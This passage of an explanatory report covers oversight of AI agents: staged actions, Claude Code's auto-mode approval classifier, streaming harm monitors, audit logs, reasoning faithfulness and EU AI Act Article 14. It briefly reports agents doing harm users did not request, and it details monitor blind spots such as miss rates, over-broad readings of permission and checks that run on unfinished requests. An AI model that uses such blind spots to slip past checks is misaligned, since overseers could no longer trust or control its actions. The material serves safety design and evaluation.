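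People may hurry through a long list of changes. At ten seconds per change, reviewing 60 takes ten minutes. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment noticed less after 50 prompts, users could also notice less near the end of a list of 50 changes, though that experiment didn't test lists. A careless click would also do more damage, because it would commit the whole list. The platform could reduce this risk by grouping edits that it can exactly reverse and asking separately about each message, deletion or payment.

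If users can approve some changes and reject others, the platform has to record which changes depend on others. Suppose the agent proposes a new issue and a comment that links to it. If the user rejects the issue but approves the comment, the link leads nowhere. The platform also has to check for conflicts at the end, as a database with optimistic concurrency control does, because a colleague may have edited the same issue while the user was reading the list.

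Staging covers only what the agent writes, so rejecting the list doesn't take back searches that the agent has already sent to outside companies.

### Automatic checks before execution

A program can judge each action faster than a person and doesn't tire during a long session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without a check. A language model decides whether the user has authorised other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages.

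The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, block or allow, and leans towards blocking. If it answers "block", the same model reasons about the action and decides again. The table shows how the second stage changed the error rates.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
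| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the check usable, since blocking one in 12 harmless actions would constantly interrupt the work, but it also lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

This design also keeps the average delay low. If the fast stage took 0.3 seconds and the reasoning took 4 seconds, the average delay for a harmless action would be 0.3 + 0.085 × 4, or 0.64 seconds. A harness can hide this delay by running the tool in a private copy while the check runs and publishing the result only if the action passes.

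The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the model to a wrong decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

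This kind of error is likely to be more common when the user's message is unfinished. Suppose someone says, "Delete the old branches on the server... actually, just list them." A check that runs during the pause correctly approves the deletion based on the words so far, and the agent deletes the branches. The harness can use an early check to approve preparation, but it should check the action again against the complete request before committing it.

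The state of the project can also change between the check and the action. Before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode gives the check the project's current status. If the harness checks a speculative call a minute before committing it, the user may have edited a file in the meantime, which would make the verdict out of date.

Some evidence from real use also favours automatic checks. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

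### Monitors that read unfinished output

A streaming monitor scores a model's text as it is written and can stop the model partway through. Like an agent that acts early, the monitor has to decide on partial evidence. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or dangerous instructions.

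A streaming monitor can make two errors that a monitor of finished text can't. It can stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one after the user has already seen the dangerous part. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a simple way to trade one error against the other. The monitor labels each token and stops the response once it has labeled k of them harmful. A low k catches more harmful responses but also stops more harmless ones.

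Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, instead trained a monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast how harmful a partial response is likely to become. For each partial response in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and another model scored how harmful the 16 results were. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. It can therefore give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear.

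The researchers tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful responses. A stop counted as on time if it came before the end of the first harmful sentence. They measured false alarms on harmless responses that use suspicious-sounding words. They also tried training on only the worst or the mildest of the 16 continuations. They compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point at which the text has already become harmful.

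| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average continuation | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, mildest continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 4.5% can be a problem when harm is rare. If 10 in 10,000 responses are harmful, StreamGuard would stop about nine of them on time and also stop about 450 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate for ordinary text should be lower, because the researchers chose harmless responses that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

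Error rates also vary between tests. HaloGuard 2.0, the monitor that Lenin and colleagues built, missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in one set and gave false alarms on 4.9% of the harmless ones. In another set, it missed 7.9% but gave false alarms on 27.0%. An early version based its classifications mostly on the user's question rather than the answer. Given a safe and a harmful answer to the same question, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. Further training on such pairs cut its false alarms across six tests by 38%.

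Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should stop a response before anything harmful appears. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared monitors with human labels on 300 responses and found that two, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to stop too early. Kavumba and colleagues want the monitor to anticipate harm, and they count any stop before the end of the first harmful sentence as on time. Stopping ordinary text too early wastes a useful answer, but stopping before the call closes may be the only way to prevent a payment or deletion.

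A monitor that checks a response as the model writes it can stop a harmful response several seconds before it would have ended. The monitor in *SentGuard* (2026) checks text sentence by sentence. On five sets of harmful responses, it saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, or 1.3 to 9 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The stop may still come after the first harmful words, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) warns that users of a streaming interface may see some harmful text before any stop.

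The monitors take little time. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the 20 milliseconds per token that a model takes when writing 50 tokens a second. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token, but that figure divides the monitor's time across 64 conversations sharing one graphics processor. Each conversation still waits 23.7 milliseconds for a decision, slightly longer than the model takes to write a token.

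A monitor can gain more time by predicting whether the answer will be unsafe while the model is still reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained a simple probe to do this from the activations of reasoning models. It did better than people, language models and other classifiers that read the reasoning as text, and it worked well even on early parts of the reasoning. The text sometimes misled both the people and the classifiers. A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses another company's model usually can't add one.

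All these results concern written responses rather than tool calls. Lenin and colleagues exclude tool calls unless they appear as text in the response. The difference matters most when a monitor raises the alarm too late. In a written response, a delay of one sentence means the user reads one harmful sentence, but if the harness runs each tool call as soon as it closes, the same delay can mean that an e-mail has already been sent and can't be recalled. A test of monitors for such an agent should measure how long before the commit point they raise the alarm.

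### What a log has to record

Someone who investigates a mistake afterwards needs a record of the work the agent discarded as well as the work it used. Suppose a harness looks up Dana's address on a guess, and the user then corrects the name to Daniel:

| Seconds | Log entry |
|---|---|
| −1.3 | The speculator predicts a lookup of Dana's address from "Send the report to Dana" |
| −1.2 | The harness sends the lookup to the contacts service |
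| −0.4 | The service returns the address |
| 0.2 | The transcript changes to "no, to Daniel", and the harness discards the result |

A log that contained only the calls the agent used would have no trace of Dana. Marking the lookup as "cancelled" would be misleading too, since the service had answered 0.6 seconds before the harness dropped the result. To avoid such gaps, the log should record:

- each guess, what produced it, and the input available at that moment
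- each call that left the harness, with its exact arguments, its time and the service that received it
- whether the agent used, discarded or cancelled the call, and whether the tool had already run
- each approval or automatic verdict, and the exact version of the call it covered
- the time of the commit and of any later reversal or compensation

The harness has to keep this record even when the user rejects everything. GitLab's proposal would hold the platform's own audit entries, along with notifications, until the commit, so the ordinary audit log would not show that the agent had proposed a staged deletion if the user rejected it. A complete log also reduces privacy, since it preserves abandoned searches.

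Exact times matter because reasoning written after an action cannot have caused it. Suppose a harness sends a message to Dana at −0.5 seconds, and at 1.2 seconds the model writes, "Dana manages this project, so she should receive the report." The timestamps show that something else triggered the message, perhaps a guess from the first half of the request. A reader who sees only the final transcript could mistake the model's sentence for the reason.

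An agent prepares a staged action at one time and commits to it at another, and each step needs its own explanation. For example, a small model might draft a message at one second, and the main model might decide at four seconds that the message is right. The main model's reasoning can explain why the harness sent the message, but not why the small model drafted it. If the log merges the two steps into one entry, an investigator can't tell which model made the mistake.

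Reasoning written before an action doesn't prove what caused the action either, because the model may have settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests for this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. As visible reasoning becomes weaker evidence, investigators will have to rely more on records of what the agent did.

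### Intervention under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

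The rule sets no reaction time. Suppose a recruitment agent sends each rejection as soon as it has scored an application. An instant stop button can prevent the remaining rejections, but it doesn't reverse those already sent. It is debatable whether this counts as a safe state. Holding the rejections until someone has reviewed them would fit the rule's wording better, because the overseer could still override each one.

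Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide these systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated. A design that interrupts people less often and shows them more of the consequences might help more than a warning.

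These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A system on the market before the 2027 date generally has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

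### How staging can give an overseer more time

Preparing early doesn't have to weaken oversight. Two agents might both send the report to Daniel at 5.2 seconds. One works in strict order, shows the message when the call closes at 4.8 seconds, and sends it immediately. The other does part of the work while the user is speaking and has the message ready at 2.0 seconds, but the harness stages it.

| | Strict order, sends at once | Prepares early, then holds |
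|---|---|---|
| Complete message appears | 4.8 s | 2.0 s |
| E-mail leaves | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Time to review it | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |

The second agent gives the user eight times as long to check the message, and Daniel receives it no later. The designer can also have the agent send the message 0.7 seconds earlier, at 4.5 seconds. That would still leave 2.5 seconds for review, more than the two that the user needs.

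The advantage can be larger for a whole task. A sequential agent that acts immediately may send its first message before anyone can tell that its last step will fail. An outbox like Cordon's lets the overseer examine every message and purchase together before any of them leaves the computer.

The benefit disappears if the designer uses all the saved time to send sooner. Staging also can't provide this benefit when a tool acts immediately, such as a hotel system that confirms a room only by charging for it. The overseer then has to judge the request before the harness sends it, using whatever information the agent has by that point.
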